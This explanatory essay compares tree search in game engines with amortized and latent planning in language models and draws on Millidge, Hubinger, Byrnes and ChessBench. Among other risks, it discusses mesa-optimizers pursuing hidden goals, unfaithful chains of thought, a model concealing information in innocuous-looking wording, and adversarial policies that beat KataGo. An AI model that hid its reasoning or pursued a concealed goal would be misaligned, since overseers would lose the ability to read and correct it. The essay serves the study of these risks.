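# Explicit tree search in game engines and learned planning in language models: which safety lessons carry over

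## How a game engine plans and how a language model plans

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. One successful family of engines combines a neural network, which learned the game by playing against itself, with a search program written by people, which uses the network to explore continuations before each move. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, and the open-source engines Leela Chess Zero (for chess) and KataGo (for Go) follow its design. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also neural networks, but they produce text, normally without a hand-written search program. To the extent that a language model plans, it does so in the network's own computation or in reasoning that it writes out before it answers.

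People who work on AI safety care about the comparison partly because game engines are convenient to study. They play far above human level, the rules determine who won, and the networks are small. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) analyzed the internals of a Leela network with one workstation and two graphics cards. Work of this kind has produced much evidence on how to oversee a planning system, how to read its plans and how an opponent can make it fail. Researchers disagree about how much of that evidence holds for language models, and the disagreement is largely about where in each system the planning happens.

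### Planning, policy and value

Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and judging where they lead. A chess player is planning when they work out that a capture allows a recapture, which leaves a rook undefended. Another player could make the same capture from habit, without planning, so the moves alone don't show whether a system plans. Explicit search is planning done by a program that people wrote, which builds future lines and compares them one by one.

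The search program in an AlphaZero-type engine relies on two judgements from the network. DeepMind (2017), announcing AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which played only Go), explained that earlier versions had used two separate networks, a policy network to select the next move and a value network to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero merged the pair into one network with two outputs. AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo kept that design, but the old names have stuck:

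- The **policy network** is the part that gives each possible move a probability before any search takes place.
- The **value network** is the part that estimates how good the position is for the player to move. In AlphaZero the estimate is one number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win), with 0 for a draw. Leela's network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the engine subtracts the loss from the win to get back to a single number.

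Both outputs come from a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. The board goes in as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layers give the result. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass uses the same 15 for an obvious recapture as for a queen sacrifice that forces mate six moves later.

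An engine could play whichever move the policy rates highest, and it would already play well. But to use more computation on a hard position, it has to run the network more than once, and the search program decides which positions to run it on.

### One visit, step by step

AlphaZero-type engines use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program keeps a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a legal move leading to a new position, which has branches of its own. One pass down the tree is called a visit (the papers also say "simulation" or "playout"), and visits per move measure how much an engine searches. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced those games with the value network in AlphaGo Zero, which they describe in *Mastering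 the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

For every move in the tree, the program stores a prior P (the policy's probability for the move), the number n of visits that went through it, and Q, the average of all evaluations returned from below it.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program computes a score for each move and follows the move with the highest score. It does the same in the next position, and the next, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
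2. **Expand.** The program adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. **Evaluate.** One forward pass supplies priors for the new branches and a value for the new position. If the game is over at that point, the program skips the network and scores the result from the rules.
4. **Back up.** The value travels back along the path to the root. At each move on the way, n goes up by one and Q becomes the new average. The sign flips at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

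When the visits run out, the engine plays the root move that has the most of them.

The score in the selection step is where most of the cleverness lies:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q, P and n are the three numbers stored for the move, N is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term relative to Q. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and few visits. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time the search visits this one. Early in a search the bonus dominates and the visits follow the policy, but the bonus later fades and the choice depends mainly on Q. Engine builders choose c by experiment. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, used 1.1. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts at 1.25 and increases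 c with the visit count, to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

The engine plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest Q, because a move visited only once can have a high Q due to one misjudged position. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average holds up as the search keeps returning to it. In actual play, Leela stops searching early once no other move can catch up with the leader in visits.

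### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, every visit to A returns 0.1, every visit to B returns 0.5 and every visit to C returns 0.0. In a real search, each visit reaches a different position, so the returns vary and Q changes. In this example, c is 1, Q is 0 for an unvisited move, and N is 1 plus the number of visits so far.

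On the first visit, √N is 1 and no move has any visits, so each move's score is its prior. The search picks A, which scores 0.6. On the second visit, A has a Q of 0.1 and scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.52, while B scores 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.42, so the search picks A again. On the third visit, A's score drops to 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.73 / 3 = 0.45 and B's rises to 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52. The search therefore visits B for the first time, which returns 0.5. On the fourth visit, B's score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.80.

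| Visit | √N | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.22 | B |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.24 | B |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.26 | B |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.28 | A |

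After eight visits, A has 3, B has 5 and C has 0. The engine plays B, although the policy network rated A twice as likely. The eighth visit went to A because its bonus had grown while the engine was visiting B, not because the engine had found anything new about A.

The search ends after 32 visits without trying C, which it would have first visited on the 33rd. If C had been a sacrifice that wins immediately, the search would have missed it. A low prior doesn't rule out a move, but it delays the move's first visit, and a search with a small budget may end before then.

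The result also depends on small implementation choices. In the published AlphaGo Zero rule, N is the sum of the visits to the moves, without the extra 1. The example then ends with 2, 6 and 0 visits (taking A first, since every score starts at zero), which changes little. The treatment of unvisited moves matters much more. AlphaGo Zero starts them at 0, as the example does, but the engine in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) treats them as losses, with a value of −1. With that value, all eight visits in the example go to A, and the search doesn't try B until the eighteenth visit. That engine also uses a larger c, about 2.5, which makes the search try neglected moves sooner, but A still leads B by five visits to three after eight, so the engine would play A. KataGo takes a middle course and gives an unvisited move the value of the position it is played from, minus a small deduction.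 The priors and the values are the same in all of these cases, so whether a short search finds the better move depends on a setting the programmer chose.

Wu also points out that if every move returned the same value, the rule would split the visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The search therefore departs from the policy's ranking only where the evaluations differ between moves, as they often do in real engines. Sandmann and colleagues studied chess puzzles that their Leela network gets wrong when it answers from a single forward pass. When they ran the search from Leela's training procedure on those puzzles, the winning move received an average of 93.1% of the visits and ranked first in 99.4% of the puzzles.

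A search can also be better than the value network that feeds it if it averages the network's evaluations over many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that this averaging lets the network's errors cancel. They contrast it with alpha-beta search, the method of traditional chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides and so can carry the largest error up to the root. They offer this as an explanation, not a measured result, but it would help explain how AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta engine of the day, while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that the value network repeats at every position below a move.

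### The training loop, and what amortization means

The network starts with random parameters, so its priors and values are useless at first. The engine plays games against itself, running a search before each move. It stores each position with the share of visits that each move received and the result of the game. Training then adjusts the parameters to move the policy towards the visit shares and the value towards the game result. The improved network guides the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

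In the example the policy's target is 0.375 for A, 0.625 for B and 0 for C. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the value that the network predicted, π is the list of visit shares and p is the list of policy probabilities. The part with the logarithm measures how badly the policy predicts the search. With the original priors it comes to 0.94, and its lowest possible value, 0.66, occurs when the policy equals the visit shares exactly.

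Suppose training makes the network match the target exactly, and the engine reaches the same position again. The search now begins with B, and eight more visits split 1, 7 and 0, so the next target is even sharper. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes this loop as search turning a policy into a better one, and training projecting the better one back into the network. The network eventually produces in one forward pass what previously required a search.

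The loop requires many games. AlphaZero's chess run used 44 million, with 800 simulations for each move. It finished in nine hours because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised processors. KataGo's main run in 2019 used 4.2 million games and took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards.

A policy that trains on its own search can also learn to ignore good moves. In the example, C's target was 0, and a move whose prior is exactly 0 never earns a bonus, so no later search would try C again, however long it ran. Real engines guard against this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root during self-play. KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, takes three quarters of the prior from the network and one quarter from noise. Wu found that this was sometimes not enough, since a good move can score badly at first and then get no further visits. He therefore had KataGo force a minimum number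 of visits on every root move that had received at least one, and subtract the forced visits from the training target when the move turned out to be poor.

Wu describes another tension in the loop, between playing more games and searching longer on each turn. The value network benefits from many quick games because it learns from only one noisy result per game, but the policy network needs long searches because a short search seldom departs far enough from the prior for the network to learn much. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a quarter of the turns (600 positions in the tree at first, later 1,000) and a much shorter one on the rest, and recorded only the turns with a full search as training data.

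The general name for what the loop does is amortization. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the term from statistics. Someone first collects a set of problems with good solutions, which takes a lot of work. A network then learns to map a problem straight to a solution. Each new problem then takes one forward pass, and over enough problems this saves more work than the initial stage required. Conjecture contrasts this with direct optimization, which works out each answer afresh when it is needed. AlphaZero used up to 800 forward passes to choose one move in training, while reading a move off the finished policy takes one. Amortized planning means using a trained network to go straight from a situation to a good action, with the work of finding solutions already done in training.

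An amortized planner's performance depends on the range of problems it learned from. In the puzzles from Sandmann and colleagues, for example, the search finds the right move, and the training target for those positions would have put nearly all its weight on that move. But positions like these most likely never came up in Leela's self-play games, so the network wasn't trained on their solutions and instead relies on patterns that work well in ordinary games.

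### What a language model does instead

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token, much as a policy network does for moves. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Ordinary use involves no tree, visit counts or backing up of values. The model has learned from a large amount of text which continuations tend to follow, and this too is amortization. Conjecture considers essentially all supervised learning to be amortization.

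How much planning fits into a single forward pass is an open question. Conjecture's post, from about 2022, argues that a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no way to branch, makes it quite hard to build a powerful search inside one pass, though it allows that larger networks or new architectures might change this. The argument is based on the network's architecture rather than on measurements. It is evidence against a search on the scale of an 800-visit tree, but it doesn't rule out a network working a few steps ahead. Researchers call it look-ahead when a network uses information about moves after the next one within a forward pass, and latent planning when a language model holds a plan in its activations without writing it down.

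The limit is looser between forward passes. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input to all later passes, so the text can serve as working memory for intermediate results. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as reasoning before its answer. A chain of a thousand tokens puts a thousand forward passes before the answer, where there might have been one. The Conjecture post describes this in a footnote as a very basic planning capability. That was fair when chain of thought was a prompting trick, but developers have since made it a central part of training. A reasoning model is a language model that has had such training and routinely writes a long chain of thought.

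Sandmann and colleagues compare the training of reasoning models with Leela's training loop. The model writes several complete chains of thought for each problem, and a checker evaluates the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. As in AlphaZero, the results of exploration are used to train the network that guided it.

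The two differ in what happens after a bad start. In MCTS, a single visit to B is enough to find that it returns 0.5, and the back-up step passes that value to the root, where it redirects the remaining visits. A sampled chain of thought runs to its end without changing the other chains, so the model finds a correct chain only as often as its existing probabilities allow. Suppose it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training samples 16 chains. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.6%. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that this is one reason reinforcement learning on language models took so long to work, since it needed models that already succeed occasionally. This is an untested interpretation in an appendix, and their experiments concern chess, but the arithmetic behind it is hard to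 dispute.

### Three places where a plan can be

Planning can take place in a program that people wrote, within a forward pass, or in written reasoning. These differ in what a supervisor can read and change, and in what makes the planning fail.

A search program leaves a complete record of its search. Anyone with access to the engine can list every line it considered, how often it visited each move and each move's average value. The record doesn't explain the network's evaluations, however. It shows that the network valued B at 0.5, but not why. The program is easy to change without retraining, since the number of visits, the constant c and the permitted moves are all settings or lines of code. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) made such a change in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* after finding that an opponent could trick KataGo into passing too early and losing. They added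 code that forbids a pass while it could still affect the result. This stopped the trick but gave KataGo a new weakness in the rare positions where passing is the right move.

Search programs fail mostly because of the neural networks they rely on. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This opponent loses to human amateurs, yet it won 72% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with KataGo searching at ten million visits per move, a setting far beyond human level. A search program also needs to know exactly what follows from each action. The rules supply this in chess and Go, but such exact knowledge is rare outside games. Conjecture notes that this kind of planning has struggled where there are very many possible actions, where chance plays a part, or where the planner can't see the whole situation.

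A forward pass also leaves a record in its activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers can copy all of them, but they aren't labeled. To read them, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to pick out one piece of information each. They then alter the activations to see whether the output changes, because a network may carry information that it doesn't use. Sandmann and colleagues instead sent the activations of Leela's middle layers directly to the output stage, which shows what move the network would have chosen at that depth. On many puzzles, a middle layer already ranked the winning move first, and the last layers replaced it with a safer one.

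Finding the right plan inside a network therefore does not guarantee that the network will act on it. The network has no "prefer safe moves" line of code to edit, but one can retrain it or push its activations in some direction. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from caution, the network solved many more puzzles but failed some it had solved before. A forward pass can fail because a problem needs more steps than there are layers, because the input is unlike anything in training, or because a habit outweighs a correct calculation. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier reports of that last kind of failure in language models, where the middle layers contained the right answer but the output followed a false example in the prompt or agreed with the user.

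Written reasoning is the easiest of all to read because it is in ordinary language, but it can vary in faithfulness, the degree to which a written chain of thought reports what decided the answer. An engine's visit counts are faithful by construction, since the program picks the move by comparing them. A language model has no such rule linking its answer to its chain of thought. The answer comes from a forward pass that takes the chain as input, along with the rest of the text, and may give it a lot of weight or very little. Conjecture's post raises a more worrying possibility, that a model could hide information in the wording of its output for later passes to use, while the text looks innocent to a person. The post gives no example of this happening.

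A developer can change written reasoning without special tools, by editing the text partway through, cutting it short, letting it run longer, or sampling ten chains and comparing the answers. An early mistake often makes the reasoning fail, because it is in the input for every later token. When a line goes badly, MCTS lowers its average value and sends the next visit elsewhere. A language model has to backtrack in the chain of thought itself, for example by writing that the last step was wrong and starting again from an earlier one. How often it does this depends on how likely its training has made that continuation.

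## The view that search and amortization are different kinds of optimizer with different risks

The distinction between direct and amortized optimization in the Conjecture post comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who intended it for assessing AI risk as well as classifying algorithms. He thinks much of the older writing on AI risk describes direct optimizers, while nearly all of modern machine learning produces amortized ones. A fear that is well founded for a search program may therefore be misplaced for a language model. If he is right, experience with AlphaZero's search is a poor guide to ChatGPT, whether that experience is reassuring or worrying.

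### The two formulas

A direct optimizer receives a case x and looks for the answer y that has the lowest cost:

g(x) = argmin over y in A of C(x, y)

Here g(x) is the system's answer, A is the set of answers it has time to examine, and C is the cost. "Argmin" means the y with the lowest cost. For a chess engine, C could be minus the value of the position after the move. The system does all its computation after it receives x, and more computing time means a larger A.

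An amortized optimizer needs a collection D of cases with solutions, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Training chooses the parameters φ of a network f so that its answers come as close as possible, on average, to the stored ones:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average over D of L(y, f_φ(x))

g(x) = f_φ*(x)

L measures the distance between the network's answer and the stored solution. Once training has found φ*, answering a new case takes one forward pass and no minimizing. Millidge wrote his formulas for a problem in Bayesian statistics. A commenter who found the notation confusing proposed versions close to the ones used here.

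The cost C does not appear in the amortized formulas, so the network learns about good answers only from D. This matters most when computing power is unlimited. In the worked example, move A returns 0.1, move B returns 0.5 and move C returns 0. A direct optimizer with enough time finds move B. If an amortized optimizer learned from club games in which 70% of players chose move A and 30% chose move B, then with unlimited computing power it would reproduce that split perfectly, and no further training on those games would make it prefer move B.

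According to Millidge, a direct optimizer tends toward the optimal solution, while an amortized optimizer tends toward the best estimate of that solution given its training data. He insists that this is what an amortized system is supposed to do. His example is a plan alignment researchers used to discuss, to ask a future GPT model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The internet text of 2022 contains a lot of speculation about what such a book might say, but not the book itself, so a better GPT would imitate the speculation better. It could produce the real book only by generalizing wrongly, which a more capable model should do less often.

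### The safety argument

Millidge argues that a direct optimizer, the kind that searches, is limited mainly by the time and hardware it has for working through an exponentially growing tree. With enough of both, it can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. It also needs hardly any data, since a chess program with the rules and an enormous computer could play arbitrarily well without having seen a game. People do control the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, so safety work on such a system has to concentrate on getting that rule right. Millidge thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had this kind of AI in mind.

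An amortized agent handles a new situation by extending the patterns in its training data. Millidge thinks that neural networks almost certainly can't do this accurately arbitrarily far from the data. More computing power lets them fit the data more closely. If dangerous behavior has low probability in the data, it should also have low probability in a bigger, better-trained model. The main remaining risk would then be misgeneralization, where the network makes dangerous behavior more likely than the data warrant. He also expects amortized systems to improve along power laws, smooth curves on which each further gain takes far more computation than the last.

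He concludes that amortized agents are probably safer overall, because they are much less likely to make sudden jumps in capability from very little data. He also concludes that the design of the dataset matters as well as that of the reward, and that developers might be able to give such an agent a rough, general sense of human values, which he thinks is impossible with a direct optimizer.

The argument is weakest on predictability. Millidge claims that, at least in theory, developers could characterize an amortized agent's behavior on unfamiliar inputs before releasing it. But the measured power laws describe average error on text similar to the training text. A commenter asked why these laws should allow precise predictions about unfamiliar inputs, given that nobody can list all such inputs. The post contains no answer. A model with a tiny average error can still fail badly on a rare input,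 and attackers will look for such inputs.

The contrast over sudden jumps is real but less sharp than Millidge makes it. If every chess position has 30 legal moves, examining every line four moves deep takes 810,000 positions, and five moves deep takes 24.3 million. Each additional move of depth requires thirty times as many positions, so brute-force search also has steeply diminishing returns. But a search engine's choice of move can change abruptly. If move C in the worked example had been a winning sacrifice, the engine would have played B after 32 visits and C after a few dozen more, with no sign of the change in the first 32 and no new training in between. A network with fixed parameters can't switch moves like this in a single forward pass.

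### Shard theory and the expected hybrid

The distinction also bears on a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward instead of by example. On the classical view, training an agent with reward produces an agent that pursues reward. Shard theory, an account of learned values developed mainly by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, starts from the observation that reward strengthens whatever behavior preceded it. On this account, training produces an agent with many drives, which different situations trigger, and none of them has to be a drive for reward.

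Millidge thinks shard theory describes amortized agents. Such an agent was optimized for reward only during training, and afterwards it repeats and extends what earned reward. He writes in the Conjecture post that for a direct optimizer, reward "is very much the optimization target". So the two camps could both be right, but about different kinds of agent. The risks would probably differ too, with a direct optimizer finding a loophole in its score and an amortized agent carrying a habit into a situation where that habit does harm.

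Shard theorists are then implicitly betting that future AI will look more like an agent without a planner than like AlphaGo. Millidge finds this quite likely, but he doesn't expect purely amortized systems. AlphaGo is already a hybrid of network and search, and people are hybrids too. Cognitive scientists find that we act from habit when a task is familiar or our minds are busy, and plan when a task is new and we have energy to spare. An engine, by contrast, uses its network in the same way on every move. Millidge's best guess for advanced AI is a mostly amortized hybrid, because a forward pass takes so much less compute than a search, though he says he is highly uncertain.

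In a reply to comments, he gave another reason to expect planning to stay the smaller part. Small errors in predicting the results of actions compound so quickly that long plans soon become unreliable, so practical planners replan at every step, using what has just happened. Planners don't face this problem in chess and Go. Planning is also easier in these games because an engine can often reject a losing line without following it to the end.

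### A searcher inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described the best-known way for this argument to fail, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training keeps whichever parameters score well, so if search is the best way to score well on a wide range of problems, training may produce a network that runs its own search. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and warned that its search might serve a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The network would look amortized from the outside but carry the risks of a direct optimizer, and it would have no tree that anyone could read.

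In a postscript, Millidge grants that this could happen and that developers would then overestimate the safety of their systems. He argues that fixed layers without loops leave little room for a powerful search. But he also gives a possible example of a small internal optimizer. Language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, possibly by running something like an iterative fitting procedure across their layers.

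One of several dissatisfied commenters objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that people assume it needs loops because they are familiar with tree-search programs. The commenter added that language models are good at imitating people who pursue goals, which suggests that the models do something close to search internally. Another answered that a network could learn enough rules of thumb to look goal-directed without searching. That seems right, but it doesn't help Millidge much, because it means behavior can't establish whether a network is searching. Researchers have to look inside the network, as they have since done with game networks and language models.

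Another complaint was that it is odd to leave hidden search to a postscript. Hidden search is what would make an amortized system dangerous in the classical way, so a claim that such systems are safer depends on its absence.

### Solutions that come from a search

The formula for amortized optimization doesn't specify where the stored solutions come from. For a model trained on human writing, they come from people, so "bounded by its data" means something like "bounded by what people have written". AlphaZero's network instead learned from the output of its own search. A commenter on the Conjecture post argued that developers with more computing power will mostly use it to generate more experience in this way, rather than to fit a fixed dataset better. As that experience grows without limit, it comes to contain whatever a direct optimizer would have found, including unwanted solutions, and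 the network learns those too.

Millidge could answer that the solutions exist before the network trains on them, so developers can inspect and filter them. The commenter anticipated this and asked whether filtering the data would be any less work than removing the bad branches from a search. For AlphaZero it clearly would not have been, because reviewing 44 million chess games by hand was impractical and the method's appeal was that it found moves people had missed. AlphaZero did need an enormous amount of data, as Millidge's argument predicts, but the data could be generated with computation alone, so this need did not keep the system near human play. The argument that an amortized agent stays close to its data is therefore much more reassuring for a model that imitates people than for one that learns from a machine's discoveries.

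### Reasoning models and success-based training

Millidge concedes in a footnote on chain of thought that written reasoning gives a language model some direct optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes inference-time scaling, in which a model performs better when it uses more computation during generation, either by reasoning for longer or by sampling several responses. Sampling fits the formula for direct optimization exactly. The model writes N answers, a scoring program rates them, and the system returns the best one, so A in the formula is the set of N samples.

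The language model still determines what goes into A, however, and if it never generates a correct answer, a billion samples won't help. The system is still a searcher, but its training data limits what it can find. One commenter cited evidence that the difference between search and amortization matters in practice. Researchers can use the same scoring model either to pick the best of many samples or to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which amortizes the picking. When they optimize too hard for an imperfect score, quality follows a differently shaped curve in each case.

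Reasoning models are a harder test for Millidge's view because of how developers train them. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token of text, and it fits the description of amortization well. The later training on checked attempts also counts as amortized under Millidge's original definitions, which include training methods that use reward only to update a policy. But in this later stage the solutions come from the model's own attempts instead of a dataset that people wrote, and the checker selects the attempts that succeed, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way.

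Millidge (2025) changed his assessment accordingly in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, writing that online reinforcement learning (where a model learns from what it is currently doing) is now creating hybrids of direct and amortized optimization, which bring new possible dangers. He called purely amortized pretrained models "an easy case for alignment". For systems that keep learning, or that eventually improve themselves, he advises checking and correcting the model throughout instead of relying on good initial values, which he compares to aiming a rocket at Mars from the launch pad and never steering it. Developers would test the model after every round, using evaluations and readings of its internals, correct any drift with further training, and pause for as long as that took. In the earlier post, he expected the training data to prevent much of this drift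 by keeping behavior close to what it had been.

### Fast gains from little information

There is now active debate about how far success-based training takes a model from its data, and much of it concerns how much information the training provides. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text can carry at most about 17 bits of information. An attempt at a task may run to 100,000 tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that reinforcement learning makes available roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. He cautions that such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

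Millidge (2026) observes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that progress is often spectacular even at that rate. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and strong gains sometimes appear within ten. He speculates that this is because most of the bits in pretraining concern things irrelevant to the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while the single bit from a checker concerns only success. The gains are narrow for the same reason, and they depend on a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

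At least for individual skills, this counts against his earlier claim that amortized agents are unlikely to jump suddenly on very little data. It supports his other claim, that training data set the bounds, because reinforcement learning moves the parameters only a short way from their pretrained values. But he warns that in a large model, a small change in the parameters can produce a large change in behavior.

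Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning Not RL*, argues for the bounds at greater length. He thinks imitation contributes far more than reinforcement learning, partly because the written reasoning of current models is still mostly legible. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't reward legibility, so if it had transformed the models, their reasoning should have drifted towards gibberish. He also cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without it generally could too, given up to a thousand or so tries. Liu and colleagues (2025), however, found some tasks that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning, no matter how many tries it had before. Byrnes warns that all these experiments used open models that are now out of date.

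In his answer to Liu and colleagues, Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A pretrained model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model solves it 36% of the time. Byrnes concludes that nothing new has entered the model, because it could already take every step. This is a reasonable account of where abilities come from, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because the model now completes a long sequence of actions on about every third attempt that it would never have completed before. An agent can stay within its training data at each step and still carry out a sequence, such as a break-in to a computer network, that it never carried out before.

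Millidge's hope that a model trained on human text will pick up human values runs into a similar difficulty. Byrnes agrees that imitation gives a model the human range of behavior, faults included. But he thinks reinforcement learning pushes the model towards ruthlessly pursuing a high score, and that the more of it developers use, the more it dilutes what the model learned from imitation. One reader replied that we can't work out how fast this happens by counting bits, because knowing which pastry a particular bakery is known for takes up space in a model without affecting safety, whereas the model's goals might take up very little space and matter enormously. Byrnes admits he can't derive a limit from first principles. He also finds it a bad sign that the comparatively small contribution of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems of this kind.

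The claim that training data limit a model has held up fairly well for what today's reasoning models know and for the individual steps they take, but badly for what they can accomplish with long sequences of steps. The claim that more computation merely produces a better fit to the data was true of pretraining, but it does not describe how developers now spend a growing part of their budgets.

### What would transfer from engines

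In its original form, the view implies that warnings about search programs would not apply to language models. People would have no particular reason to fear that a language model will overturn its earlier behavior when it gets more computing time, or that it will work through the possibilities until it finds a flaw in its objective. A search program also has a complete record and rules that a programmer can edit, but these safety advantages would not carry over either. Findings about an engine's policy network on its own should carry over better, because that network is amortized too.

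Reasoning models make this tradeoff less balanced. Developers can again get better answers by using more computation at inference time, so part of the warning about search applies to these models too. The reassurance that search can be inspected applies only in part, because a chain of thought is readable but does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

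## The view that engines are mostly learned network, so their lessons carry over

A rival view is that engines are mostly learned network, because the network is what changes as an engine improves. AlphaGo Zero ran the same search program throughout training, so all of its improvement took place in the network, which started out random. DeepMind reports that the trained engine won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion.

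If an engine's skill is mostly learned, engines and language models are both trained networks with some extra computation around them. Findings about how an engine's network fails and how training shapes it should then carry over to language models. This view has gained support since 2024 because developers now train language models in a loop that resembles AlphaZero's.

### Playing with the search switched off

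One way to test this view is to switch off the search and see how well the network plays alone. Researchers report the results as Elo ratings, which they calculate from wins, draws and losses. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A player rated 200 points lower should score about 24%.

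Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played the move it gave the highest probability. The lower rating is 89 points below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui. With one forward pass per move, the network could therefore play Go about as well as a system that had beaten a professional. But search added another 2,130 points, so the result is evidence both for and against the view that engines are mostly learned network.

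However, the network in an engine like this is designed to work with search. The search has to run it hundreds of times per move, so engine builders give up some accuracy for speed. A fairer test would use a network built to play without search.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran that test at Google DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labeled moves, and the labeling would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The team released the data as a benchmark called ChessBench.

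They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's judgements from the position alone. They compared three prediction targets:

- **Action values.** The network receives a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.
- **State values.** The network receives only a position and predicts the chance of winning for the player to move. To play, a program tries out each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the worst position.
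- **Behavioral cloning.** The network predicts which move Stockfish ranks first. It chooses a move in one forward pass, as a policy network does.

Playing by values takes about 30 forward passes per move. The state-value method also uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead, so it is a very shallow search that never examines the opponent's replies.

The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers and predicted action values. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. It earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data and almost every full game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

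Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299, almost 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes escape defeat. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably. Strong human players who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. The rating against people is therefore a poor guide to how close the network comes to the strength of an engine that searches.

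### What made the network stronger

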